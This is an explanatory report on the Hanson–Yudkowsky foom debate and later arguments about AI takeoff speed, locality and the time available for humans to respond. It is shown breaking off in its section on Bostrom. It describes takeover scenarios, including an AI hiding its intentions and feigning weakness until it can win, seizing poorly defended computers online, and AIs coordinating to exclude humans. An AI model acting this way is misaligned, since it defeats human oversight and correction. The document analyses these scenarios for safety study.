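# How AI takeoff scenarios lasting months to years emerged from the Hanson–Yudkowsky "foom" debate

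## What the 2008 debate was about, and what "takeoff speed" means

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI with roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine smarter than its designers would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a smarter one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Much of the later argument about how quickly it could happen starts from a 2008 dispute between two bloggers.

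Robin Hanson was an economist at George Mason University. Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on AI theory at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit he had co-founded, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They debated each other on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, from June to December 2008, with guest posts from Carl Shulman and James Miller. In June 2011 they debated again before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street. MIRI collected the posts and the transcript in a free 730-page e-book, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself explosively. In the rest of this report, it means more narrowly a takeoff within hours to weeks, driven by one AI improving itself.

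Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that somebody should already be working out how to make it friendly. They differed modestly over the route. Hanson expected emulations (software copies of scanned human brains) to come before hand-coded AI, and Yudkowsky expected the reverse. In a post of 18 November 2008, Hanson wrote that their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI "will suddenly and without warning change from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". He put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

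That one probability covers the claims that the AI is a single system, that it changes suddenly, that nobody gets a warning, and that it ends up stronger than everyone else. A person can reject any of these and accept the rest, and much of the later confusion about "speed" comes from people rejecting different ones.

### How fast was "suddenly"?

The debate never settled on how long takeoff would last. When Hanson first tried to write out Yudkowsky's argument, the AI went from below human intelligence to conquering the world in a few days. In later posts it took a few weeks, and then roughly one week. Some years later, Hanson's *Foom Debate, Again* used a weekend as the example. Haggstrom (2013), writing about the book when it came out, described Yudkowsky's scenario as taking perhaps weeks or even hours.

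These summaries are all by other people, and Yudkowsky was less committed to a figure than they suggest. He thought he could use his theory of intelligence to predict that progress would accelerate, but not to predict a doubling time. Hanson calculated that the one-week version would require capability to grow by over twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded wrong for a week, except perhaps at the tail end. He pictured "some number of years" of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude until it had nanotechnology, then further growth.

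Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about speed partly because they measured it from different starting points. Hanson's week begins with a weak, unnoticed AI and ends with one that can take over the world. Yudkowsky's fast phase excludes the years before the AI can improve itself in a sustained way. A later essay, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, likewise gives his 2008 position as anything from a few hours to a few years, depending on where the measurement starts.

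On 11 December 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that the core of his argument would hold even if a foom took two years rather than a week. He preferred to measure time in serial operations, the steps a processor performs one after another. A 2 GHz chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> of them in a week, 10<sup>17</sup> in two years and 10<sup>19</sup> in a century. He regarded this range as narrow, and a week and two years differ by only a factor of a hundred within it, though that difference would be enormous for a government trying to respond.

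### Locality

If two years would do as well as a week, the length of the takeoff cannot have been their main disagreement. Hanson reached much the same view as he wound up his side in December, writing that "the real sticking point seems to be locality". In a local takeoff, a single project outgrows the rest of the world. Hanson could easily imagine very fast growth across the whole AI sector, with many developers selling to customers, sharing standards and copying each other's improvements, but he could not see one of them pulling vastly ahead.

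Hanson based this view on a distinction between a mind's architecture, meaning its few most basic design features, and its content, meaning the many small modular things it knows and can do. He thought a mind's abilities come mostly from its content. Content accumulates slowly, many people contribute to it, and it spreads easily, so he expected a loner starting from scratch to lose to a community that shares. In 2011 he compared minds to cities. Someone could lay out a better-designed New York in the desert, but few people would move there, because a city's value lies mostly in what has already collected in it.

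Hanson also imagined a firm named UberTool that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can emerge and dominate most industries. The nearest real attempt he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's. In the 1960s, Engelbart's team built a working hypertext system and the first computer mouse. Its stated aim was to use better tools to make still better ones. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and that an AI in a basement would need those insights too.

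Yudkowsky found the comparison baffling, and he had a point. Engelbart's tools did not change their users' brains, whereas an AI that rewrites itself changes the thing doing the inventing. Yudkowsky thought intelligence depended mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insights, which one team could have before the others. He added that existing AI projects, unlike firms in an economy, wrote their own code and took little from each other, much as species do not exchange genes.

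Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how many insights a system would need to overtake the world. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply its power by about a million, which he thought was nowhere near enough. Yudkowsky answered in 2011 that one or two might suffice if they let a machine learn at a different rate altogether. Neither had much evidence. Hanson drew his from innovation among humans, and Yudkowsky relied on the single case in which human intelligence arose.

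In *Debating Yudkowsky*, his account of the 2011 event, Hanson added that an advantage favours a local takeoff only if some competing teams lack it. The raw speed of silicon and the ability to edit one's own code do not count, because every team has them. Even a huge advantage can leave the leader's share of the world unchanged if everybody gets it. The motion was accordingly about whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first farmers and industrialists did of theirs. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson did not give this result much weight, since in his experience contrarians usually win such votes.

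Yudkowsky also feared a takeoff shared among many AIs, because he expected them to coordinate easily to cut humans out of their legal system. Hanson thought they would not do this, since they would depend on the same institutions to keep the peace among themselves. This disagreement about how AIs would treat people would remain even if the two men had agreed on timing and locality.

### Four things people call speed

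Later writers have used "takeoff speed" for at least four quantities. *Clock time* is the number of days or years between two stated points. *Discontinuity* is a jump well above the earlier trend. *Locality* is the extent to which one project outgrows the rest. *Output growth* is how quickly the world economy expands during the takeoff.

They differ in the following case. Suppose that, by some agreed measure, one company's AI has been doubling in ability every month for years, and continues to do so for eighteen months after it reaches human level. By the end of those eighteen months, it is 2<sup>18</sup>, or about 260,000, times as capable as it was at human level.

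- The clock time is eighteen months.
- There is no discontinuity, because the doubling time never changed.
- The takeoff is local if the nearest rival follows the same curve six months behind, since six missed doublings leave the rival 64 times weaker.
- World output may barely move, if the company keeps the AI in-house and sells nothing.

An economist watching output would report no takeoff, and a rival would report a catastrophe.

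The quantities are separate, but they affect each other. If ability doubled every four years instead of every month, the same six-month lag would leave the rival only about 8% behind the leader. Fast growth turns small leads into large ones, which is one reason people who expect a short takeoff also tend to expect a local one.

The term "discontinuity" can also be confusing, because smooth progress can feel like a jump. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the growth rate is the same.

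### Growth arithmetic

Economists usually quote growth in percent per year, and writers on takeoff usually quote doubling times. If a quantity doubles every *T* years, it multiplies by 2<sup>1/*T*</sup> each year.

| Doubling time | Growth over one year | Time to grow about a thousandfold (ten doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 4.7% | 150 years |
| 4 years | 19% | 40 years |
| 1 year | 100% | 10 years |
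| 1 month | 4,096-fold | 10 months |

The top row is close to how the debaters saw the world economy; Yudkowsky used a doubling time of sixteen years. The growth in the bottom row is easy to underestimate, because twelve doublings in a year multiply output by 2<sup>12</sup>. Moving from yearly to monthly doubling therefore raises the annual growth factor from 2 to 4,096.

By the same arithmetic, the sixty doublings in a week discussed in 2008 would require one every 2.8 hours. (Hanson's figure of sixty is slightly low, since twenty orders of magnitude is about sixty-six doublings.) Spread over two years, sixty doublings would still require one every twelve days. Yudkowsky's smaller range of two to six orders of magnitude is about seven to twenty doublings, which over two years means one every 37 to 110 days. A two-year takeoff is much slower than one that takes a weekend, but it would still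 be extraordinarily fast by the standards of any economy so far.

### Why tempo matters

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Takeoff speed affects this risk because it determines how long people have to notice the danger and respond. When Yudkowsky allowed for a two-year foom, Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that the foom would still be local, and that keeping a project secure for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of".

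Both replies are partly right. Extra months help only if somebody outside the project can see what is happening and has the means to act. That time could be lost if the project were kept secret, or if the AI understood its position well enough to pretend to be weaker than it was. If the danger did become visible, the response might be drastic. Hanson expected that a world that shared Yudkowsky's fears would regulate AI as severely as nuclear weapons.

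More time also changes what preparation is possible. In a sudden takeoff, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, researchers must prepare their safety methods beforehand, without trial and error, though whoever has the first AI can act alone. In a gradual takeoff, they can test systems slightly below human level and involve governments, but the outcome then depends on ordinary political and commercial competition, which nobody controls.

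From here on, *intermediate tempo* means that a takeoff or a loss of control unfolds over months to a few years. The term refers only to clock time. An intermediate takeoff may be local or shared, may follow the earlier trend or break from it, and may or may not come with a surge in world output. Takeoff and loss of control also need not follow the same timeline, since people could lose control early in a long takeoff or some time after a short one. By this definition, Yudkowsky's two-year foom is a local takeoff at intermediate tempo. He did not think it the likely case, because he expected self-improvement either to fizzle out or to run away.

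## Yudkowsky's argument that AI would skip the middle speeds

Yudkowsky argued against a gradual takeoff in *Hard Takeoff*, a post of 2 December 2008 included in his e-book with Hanson. In a "hard" takeoff, an AI gains power so quickly that it soon dominates the world, while in a "soft" one people can follow what is happening. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would either run out of useful improvements and stall, or find that each improvement made the next one easier and improve faster and faster. To land in between, it would need "an exactly right law of diminishing returns" to carry it through what he called the soft takeoff keyhole.

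### From a fixed improver to one that improves itself

Yudkowsky illustrated the argument mathematically with compound interest on a bond that pays a fraction *m* of its value each year. An owner who spends the interest collects a total of *y* = *mt* per unit invested after *t* years. An owner who reinvests it earns more as the holding grows, so *dy/dt* = *my*, where *y* is now the value of the holding, and each unit invested grows to *e<sup>mt</sup>*. At 5% for a century, the first owner collects five times the original investment, and the second ends up with about 148 times the original investment.

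Yudkowsky compared this change of equation to an AI beginning to rewrite itself. Until then, the process doing the improving stays much the same while its product gets better. Natural selection built human brains, but better brains did not make natural selection work any better. Human brains then built science, which has not yet redesigned the brain. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms also gets better at making further improvements. Yudkowsky pointed out that computer chips were already improving exponentially with researchers who thought at a fixed speed. He found it hard to believe that chips would stay on the same exponential curve once the researchers themselves ran on them.

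The bond example illustrates the effect of reinvestment but doesn't prove anything about AI. Yudkowsky writes the general change as *y* = *f(t)* becoming *dy/dt* = *f(y)*, where *f* is an amount in the first equation and a rate in the second.

Yudkowsky had real examples of self-improvement that stalled. An optimizing compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster. If it works on its own code, it speeds itself up once and then has nothing left to change. Eurisko, an AI system by Douglas Lenat, could revise its own rules of thumb, including the rules for revising rules, but after a while it found no more useful revisions. Yudkowsky compared runaway self-improvement to a chain reaction in a pile of uranium. If each splitting atom causes, on average, fewer than one further split, the reaction dies out. If it causes more than one, the reaction grows, and adding more uranium can be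 enough to raise the average above one.

Yudkowsky used evolution to argue against returns diminishing at the rate needed for a middle-speed takeoff. Human brains are only about three times as large as those of a typical primate of our size, and the later steps in human evolution did not take ten times as long as the earlier ones. In a post from the day before *Hard Takeoff*, quoted in the wiki page *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff*, he was inclined to say that observed history ruled out the curves such a takeoff would require. He allowed for small loopholes, such as the curves changing completely just past the part we know.

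That loophole looks larger than Yudkowsky made it sound, because evolution can show at most that returns held up as far as the human level, which is where a takeoff begins. He did think it odd that easy improvements should run out at about the level of the human brain. Phil Goetz, a programmer who had helped design a system for AIs to share code, doubted even the evidence from the past. He suggested that conditions might have favoured intelligence only for a while, and that only a species that had benefited would be around to discuss it.

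Yudkowsky also expected sudden jumps to interrupt any smooth progress. He imagined an AI that would need fifty years to finish its planned improvements, but that might seize badly defended computers across the internet and gain thousands of times as much hardware in minutes. It might also come to understand AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on it, at which point he expected "the real FOOM" to begin.

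Yudkowsky's numbers for the hardware jump are less decisive than the scenario he built around them. He allowed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make the AI only ten times faster at improving itself, so its fifty-year programme would take five years. He expected it to take less time than that because each improvement would speed up later ones, but how much less depends on the same unknown returns.

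On 3 December Yudkowsky listed the paths his analysis permitted, including a gradual one. Programmers with only a partial understanding of intelligence might push a system smoothly upwards, perhaps to average human ability, if it could not improve itself and already used a great deal of hardware. He thought this less likely than a runaway but could not rule it out. He did rule out the system continuing smoothly past a very clever human at the same gentle pace. The keyhole argument therefore allows years of slow progress before AI reaches human level.

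### Is there a keyhole in the equation?

One commenter on *Hard Takeoff* called its choice between stalling and exploding a false dichotomy, because *m* in *dy/dt* = *my* can take any value and no particular value separates fast growth from slow. The commenter was right, since the equation produces steady exponential growth, which neither stalls nor explodes. A thousandfold gain takes 6.9/*m* years, which is about eight months if *m* is 10 per year and a little over two years if *m* is 3.

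Yudkowsky could reply that the equation assumes returns exactly proportional to ability, which is the coincidence he thought unlikely. One can test this by replacing *my* with *my<sup>p</sup>*, where *p* measures how strongly ability speeds up further improvement. If *p* is 1, doubling the AI's ability doubles its rate of improvement. If *p* is 2, the rate quadruples, and if *p* is 0.5, it rises by only 41%. With ability starting at 1, a thousandfold gain takes the following times.

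| *p* | Time if *m* = 1 per year | Time if *m* = 100 per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61 years | 7 months |
| 0.9 | 10 years | 36 days |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 25 days |
| 1.1 | 5 years | 18 days |
| 2 | 1 year | 3.6 days |

Whether *p* is above or below 1 determines the eventual shape of the growth curve, but not how long the first thousandfold gain takes. Above 1, growth would become infinite on a definite date if physics allowed, while below 1 the percentage growth rate keeps falling. An AI with *p* above 1 can take five years to make the thousandfold gain, and one with *p* below 1 can make it in seven months.

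Yudkowsky's argument is stronger against a takeoff that stays smooth indefinitely than against one that lasts two years. The philosopher Toby Ord also allows for a self-improving AI that only multiplies the speed of progress by some factor, without causing an intelligence explosion or quickly stalling. Later researchers built numerical models of the feedback and tried to estimate its strength, which Yudkowsky had not attempted.

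### The antiprediction

A week later, Yudkowsky offered an argument that did not depend on feedback. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, posted on 9 December 2008, he described a man who thought he had a fifty-fifty chance of winning the lottery, because he would either win or not. The man was assigning a 50% probability to one combination among millions. "You won't win" only denies an outcome he had overrated, though it sounds to him like a bold forecast. Yudkowsky called such a statement an antiprediction.

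He thought people made the same mistake about time. Takeoff in under a week sounds extreme because humans live by days and years, units that have no special status in physics. He proposed that any AI that fooms at all would probably need fewer than 10<sup>15</sup> serial operations at 2 GHz (a week) or more than 10<sup>19</sup> (a century). He thought takeoff was unlikely to fall in the narrow range between, and added that an AI on the slower schedule would lose to a faster one.

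Yudkowsky's arithmetic is right, with some rounding. At two billion steps per second, 10<sup>15</sup> steps take 5.8 days and 10<sup>19</sup> take 158 years; a century is 6.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> steps. He also correctly put a week at 10<sup>49</sup> Planck intervals, which are extremely short units of time used in physics.

The claim that the gap is small is doubtful. The gap covers four orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, which is small only if the alternatives cover many more. The argument also assumes that each order of magnitude is about equally likely, so that a takeoff of one to ten seconds is about as probable as one of one to ten years. Statisticians call this a flat prior on a logarithmic scale. The next table shows the effect of changing either assumption.

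| Assumption about how long takeoff lasts | Below 10<sup>15</sup> steps | Between | Above 10<sup>19</sup> steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every order of magnitude equally likely, from one processor step to the age of the universe | 56% | 15% | 30% |
| Every order of magnitude equally likely, from an hour to a thousand years | 31% | 58% | 12% |
| Every year equally likely, up to a thousand years | about 0.002% | 16% | 84% |

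With the widest range, a takeoff in the gap is unlikely, but much of that range consists of takeoffs lasting less than a second or longer than human history. If the limits are an hour and a thousand years, more than half of the probability falls in the gap that was supposed to be negligible. Takeoffs lasting from two months to five years, roughly the intermediate tempo, get about 5% of the probability in the first row and 21% in the second. A flat prior over years instead of orders of magnitude makes a one-week takeoff almost impossible.

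None of these priors is obviously right. The man's fifty-fifty estimate was wrong because a lottery machine makes every combination equally likely, but nobody knows of a comparable process that determines the length of a takeoff. The keyhole argument has the same weakness. The middle values of *m* are a narrow target only if probability is spread over the possible values in a certain way. The time to grow by a given factor is inversely proportional to *m*, so spreading probability evenly over *m* does not spread it evenly over growth times.

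Yudkowsky put little weight on the calculation. He called it "a pretty naive version of the timescale story" and offered it as an example of how a modest claim can sound startling. Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate, written for Hanson and Yudkowsky's e-book, omits this caveat. Sotala wrote that if an AI is likely to become superintelligent at all, it is likely to do so outside the gap, "so it will take less than a week or more than a century".

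Some readers took the week literally. A commenter called Unknown paid Yudkowsky $10 in return for a promise of $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody built a superintelligence without attention to its friendliness and the world survived. Asked how long the world would have to last, Unknown suggested a week, understanding Yudkowsky to believe that an AI could take over in that time. But just two days after the antiprediction, Yudkowsky had allowed for a foom lasting two years, which falls in the exact middle of the gap on his scale.

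His remark about competition does not rule out the middle speeds either. A two-year AI would beat a hundred-year AI just as surely as a one-week AI would. It would lose to a one-week AI only if somebody started one before the two years were up.

### What the commenters objected to

Goetz made the most persistent objections in the original threads. He asked how Yudkowsky could allow a takeoff of an hour or a day but rule out six months if he could not predict its course quantitatively. Yudkowsky replied with an analogy to the asteroid Apophis. Astronomers may be able to calculate the size of the keyhole, the small region an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth, even if they cannot predict the asteroid's exact path. In the same way, he could expect an AI to miss the range of human timescales without knowing where it would end up.

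Astronomers know the size of the keyhole and have measured the asteroid's orbit, so they can estimate how likely it is to pass through. Yudkowsky had nothing equivalent to the orbit measurements for AI, so his comparison doesn't show that AI is unlikely to develop at a middle speed. He added that temperatures that suit people are the exception, because most of the universe is much hotter or much colder than the Earth. But temperatures across the universe are a poor guide to the temperature of an office, because people build offices for their own use.

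Goetz next raised a similar objection, that people would do all the early work on an AI, perhaps for many years, and that even a very intelligent AI would depend for a time on the human economy to make its parts. He questioned only the first year or decade of the process. He thought that if the foom could not begin until an AI could rewrite a textbook, the world might get years or decades of warning.

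Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering that Sotala includes in his summary, quantifies Goetz's point. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *n* times faster, the whole becomes 1/[(1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*] times faster. If AI does 90% of the work on its successors almost instantly and people do the other 10% at their usual pace, progress speeds up at most tenfold, so ten years of research takes about a year. If the human share falls to 1%, the same research takes about five weeks. The middle speeds therefore last as long as people, factories or experiments account for a substantial part of the work.

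Yudkowsky's theory was about what happens once that share approaches zero. A week later, Goetz complained that he and Yudkowsky kept talking past each other. Goetz would say that the climb to the first genius-level AI might happen at human speed, and Yudkowsky would answer that the climb must eventually become much faster, although both claims can be true.

Goetz also doubted that self-improvement would run away at all. He thought that research concentrated on one subject yields logarithmic returns, so steady progress requires exponentially growing resources. He wrote that the keyhole argument was convincing only if nothing in the process counteracted growth. Yudkowsky asked him for a plausible example of such a counterforce other than diminishing returns, which Yudkowsky thought history had nearly ruled out. Goetz stood by diminishing returns. Because clever people were reaching opposite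 conclusions by intuition, he asked for equations with specific numbers, but neither man produced any.

Another reader replied to Goetz that a six-month takeoff was unlikely, and that even if it happened, people would probably be unable to react because the AI could stay hidden until it was ready to take over.

Goetz thought it mattered which scenario people planned for, even if foom was the likelier one. He gave an example in which the bad scenario has a 90% chance of happening and some strategy gives people a 1% chance of surviving it, but the same strategy makes a milder scenario, with a 10% chance, deadly instead of survivable. The strategy would then add 0.9 percentage points to the overall chance of survival and subtract 10.

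### Sudden takeoff after deep learning

Yudkowsky later applied the idea of a narrow human range to ability as well as time. In 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, he wrote that an AI is either overwhelmingly stupider or overwhelmingly smarter than you. According to the passage in *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff*, AIs had been roughly as good as the best human players for "a week in late January". AIs moved through the human range more slowly in other games. Chess programs were playing in amateur tournaments by the late 1960s, but none beat the world champion in a match until 1997.

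Deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from data, led Yudkowsky to make a bigger revision. In a written discussion of takeoff in September 2021 with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, Yudkowsky conceded that deep learning had scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than his position in the debate with Hanson had suggested. He took this as a sign that reality could be more extreme than his theory required. It also meant that developers could make an AI much more capable just by training it for longer on more hardware, without the AI rewriting itself.

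Yudkowsky was confident that an AI well above the level of John von Neumann, the exceptionally gifted mathematician, could climb to superintelligence, but he was less sure what would happen before that. Tallinn had pictured an edge with a fall beyond it. Yudkowsky added a "slide" leading up to the edge, on which ability grows through scaling, and said his model did not strongly constrain how fast the slide would be. This version allows the slide to last several years, as long as the fall follows.

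The slide resembles the gradual path of December 2008, in which researchers advance a system they only partly understand. Yudkowsky wrote at the time that this outcome would count against him "to some degree". It does count against his expectations about the approach to human level, but it doesn't test his claims about AI beyond that level.

Tallinn also raised the possibility of "slow motion doom", since an AI would want to maximize its chance of winning, not its speed. Yudkowsky agreed about the AI's motive but expected that people wouldn't notice the delay. The AI would hide its intentions while it raised its chance of success from 90% to 99.9999%, and then everybody would die within seconds. People could have lost control some time earlier without knowing it. In his exchange with Paul Christiano later that year, Yudkowsky still expected ordinary life to continue until the world abruptly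 began to end.

Yudkowsky's public case relied even less on speed in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue there that people will get only one real attempt at controlling a superintelligence. Engineers must develop their methods on AIs too weak to take over, and those methods must then work the first time on an AI that is strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome is easier to predict than the path to it. Their argument depends on an AI crossing that threshold, which could happen after years of steady growth or a week of explosive growth. Slower growth would still help if it let people recognize the threshold in advance, but they doubt it would.

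Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on the safety of brain-like AI, defends sudden takeoff more directly in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He expects superintelligence to come from AI built around a fairly simple learning method, like the one he believes the human brain uses, rather than from today's large language models. He guesses that once such a system does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take only zero to thirty more person-years of research. The system would not need to improve itself to get there, because most of its power would come from the learning method.

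Byrnes's argument avoids the keyhole argument's problem with rates of return, but it relies on a discovery that nobody has made. Its main evidence is still the human brain, the single case Yudkowsky used in 2008. Steady progress in language models cannot refute Byrnes, since he expects the jump to come from somewhere else. His own range also includes middle speeds. If the work divides evenly, thirty person-years would take a team of ten three years and a team of three hundred about five weeks.

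## Middle speeds before 2018: Hanson, Bostrom and Goertzel

In June 2008, months before Yudkowsky argued that AI would skip the middle speeds, Hanson forecast a transition lasting about five years. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article in IEEE Spectrum, he looked at how fast the human economy had grown since prehistory and asked what would happen if it sped up again as it had before. The article says little about how an AI would improve itself.

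### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson divides the human past into three eras of roughly steady growth. He measures the economy of the first era by population, which rose from about 10,000 protohumans to about 4 million people over some two million years of hunting and gathering. Farming began about 10,000 years ago, and industry took over in the past few centuries.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before | Doublings so far |
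|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold | 10 |

Hanson wrote that if another change of era made growth 60 to 250 times faster, the world economy would double in a week to a month.

That is faster than his own figures imply, since fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is three weeks. A week to a month fits better with the 6.3-year doubling time Hanson estimated elsewhere for industry alone, treating the present economy as a mixture of farming and industry. In *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) used the 6.3-year figure and got a doubling about every two weeks.

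Hanson also estimated that if the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of a noticeable departure from normal fluctuations. Within two more years, it might grow a million-fold. He therefore measured the transition from when economic growth becomes unusual, regardless of what AI can do at that point.

Million-fold growth is about twenty doublings, which over two years means one every five weeks on average. The pace has to rise, because it starts at one doubling a year. If the number of doublings per year rises exponentially, the economy grows about sevenfold in the first of the two years and about 150,000-fold in the second, and by the end it is doubling every ten days. Half of the doublings fall in the last four or five months. Somebody who waited for the economy to double in a single year before taking the forecast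 seriously would have two of the five years left.

The five-year figure also depends on which earlier transition is taken as the precedent. The switch to industry took a few centuries, perhaps a third of the farming era's doubling time, and a third of fifteen years is five years. The switch to farming took a few millennia, about 1% of the hunting era's doubling time, and 1% of fifteen years is about two months. Hanson measured gradualness more carefully than this, but he too noted that a change as sharp as the switch to farming would be more sudden. Two precedents are too few to show whether the next transition would take months or several years.

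Hanson acknowledged that the historical record was thin. He thought it foolish either to be confident that the pattern would continue or to ignore it. His estimate of when the change would begin was even less precise. It was already overdue judging by the number of doublings in the hunting and farming eras, but would come by about 2075 judging by the growth of animal brains before humans.

Yudkowsky objected that June to forecasting a single growth rate for the next great innovation, whatever it turned out to be. In a post later reprinted in his e-book with Hanson, he compared a self-improving superintelligence with a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. He could believe that the drugs would cut the economy's doubling time to something like seven years. A doubling time of one month for both would be far too fast for the drugs and far too slow for the superintelligence. Hanson answered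 that his estimate was unconditional, an average over innovations he could not foresee, and that he had never claimed they would all produce the same rate. That defends the forecast as a statement about economic history, but it also means that the forecast offers little guidance to somebody who already knows the innovation will be AI.

### Workers made as fast as machines

Hanson expected machine intelligence to be the cause because of the importance of human labour, with about two-thirds of income in rich countries going directly to wages. Most other inventions improve one small part of the economy. Even radical nanotechnology would only lower the cost of the capital used in manufacturing, which was then less than a tenth of American output.

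Hanson pictured all the tasks in an economy as a landscape, with machines as a rising sea that covers the tasks they do best. So far the water had risen slowly, and automating a task had usually made the remaining human tasks more valuable. Mass production took over the assembly of cars, for example, and raised the pay of the people who designed them. But if machines came close to human ability in general, the water would reach the edge of a wide plateau, and a small rise would flood a huge number of jobs at once. Steady technical progress could therefore cause an abrupt economic change.

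Hanson gave three reasons why growth would then accelerate. A factory can produce a machine worker much faster than a family and a school can produce a human one. The cost of computing was falling much faster than the economy was growing, so the cost of workers would start to fall at that rate too. And a faster-growing economy would use more computers and spend more on improving them.

In a later post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson reduced this to the first reason. Factories can already double physical capital in weeks to months, but more machines are of little use without more people to work with them. In the standard textbook equation for output, *Y* = *K*<sup>1/3</sup>*L*<sup>2/3</sup>, *K* is capital, *L* is labour, and the exponents match labour's two-thirds share of income. Each doubling of capital alone raises output by only 26%, while doubling both capital and labour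 doubles output.

If factories can make labour as well, output becomes proportional to capital, *Y* = *AK*, which economists call an AK model. When the economy reinvests a fraction *s* of its output, capital grows at the rate *sA* and doubles every 0.69/(*sA*) years, without slowing as it accumulates. Hanson thought such an economy could plausibly double every month or so, and that it would get there within five years.

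The equation permits monthly doubling but doesn't establish it, because the result depends on *A*, the amount a unit of capital can produce in a year. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson had judged that making workers on demand "could easily double or quadruple growth rates". On its own, that would cut the doubling time from fifteen years to between four and eight, and the rest of the speedup would have to come from cheaper and better computers. In the later post, nearly all of the speedup comes from the factories. Whether they could provide it depends on how quickly an entire industrial system, including its mines and power stations, can copy itself, not just on how quickly one factory can fill another with machines.

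This mechanism does not require machines to be smarter than people. Hanson said his forecast did not depend on how fast machine intelligence improved, once machines could do most important mental work as well as people. He regarded an intelligence explosion as one of thousands of imaginable feedback loops, and thought that if it needed human-level machines to start, it would come after the factory-made workers. He also expected the monthly doublings to last only about a year before something else changed. He therefore explained in detail how the economy would reach a new speed in a few years, but said almost nothing about the period after that, when a superintelligence would appear.

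### People in an economy of machines

Hanson allowed that machine minds could be selfish or even malevolent, and that wars between robots and humans were possible. He did not expect such wars, because people rarely fight over differences such as height within a society where they trade, make friends and marry. Wars happen between largely separate nations and ethnic groups, whereas he expected robots to be well integrated into the human economy.

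Hanson did not expect people to keep their jobs. If machines could do every job, wages would fall too low for most people to live on. Owners of land, or of firms that built and supplied machines, would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy, and a small part of that wealth would be enough to live on comfortably. Hanson also expected fast machine minds to hold key positions of authority, and slow human committees and regulators to lose most of their influence. He was therefore predicting that people would lose much of their practical control over events within a few years, and relying on property rights to protect them afterwards.

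Yudkowsky answered on 3 December 2008. He still thought a shared takeoff unlikely, but granted it for the sake of argument and concluded, "This FOOM leaves humans behind".

He reasoned that improvements would pass much more easily from one AI to another than from an AI to a human brain, which nobody designed to be upgraded. People would be like a country that could not adopt new technology or receive investment. Economists usually reply that even the least productive country gains from trade by specializing in whatever it does least badly. Yudkowsky pointed out that this ignores the effort of training, supervising and checking an unreliable worker. An AI that thinks thousands of times faster than a person would not spend what felt like a year explaining a problem to get a slow and probably wrong answer.

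This is persuasive as an argument about wages, and Hanson had already conceded most of it. But it doesn't affect his claim that people could live on what they owned. That claim fails only if AIs coordinate against human owners, as Yudkowsky feared.

Carl Shulman came closer to describing how someone might take control in such a world. In November, Hanson had posted a scenario in which companies compete to build the first brain emulations. He did not expect the leader to be much more than a year ahead, and he thought winning regulatory approval and public acceptance might take months or years. Shulman replied that a government could use that lead. It would scan only people of proven loyalty, test their copies exhaustively, and regularly restore them from saved versions to keep their values from drifting. Some copies would run military robots and monitor the population. Others would do research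 at thousands or millions of times human speed, build new infrastructure within days, and extend the state's control to the whole planet.

Hanson thought that companies would pick people for sanity and earning power instead of loyalty, and that copies would quarrel as twins do. Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it to a company. Their exchange is much more specific about power than Hanson's article, but in it most of humanity loses control to the people who own the emulations. The takeover is also quick, and the months or years come before it, while the project is getting ahead.

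### Bostrom's three classes

Bostrom sorted possible takeoffs by how long they take and made the middle speed a class of its own. He defined takeoff as starting when a machine matches the general intellectual ability of a representative adult who has access to modern information and tools. It ends when a machine reaches what he calls strong superintelligence, which vastly exceeds the combined intellectual ability of present-day humanity.

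| Class | Duration | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Test different approaches in turn, train experts, negotiate treaties |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply existing institutions and systems, with no time to develop new ones |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Little beyond what they had prepared in advance |

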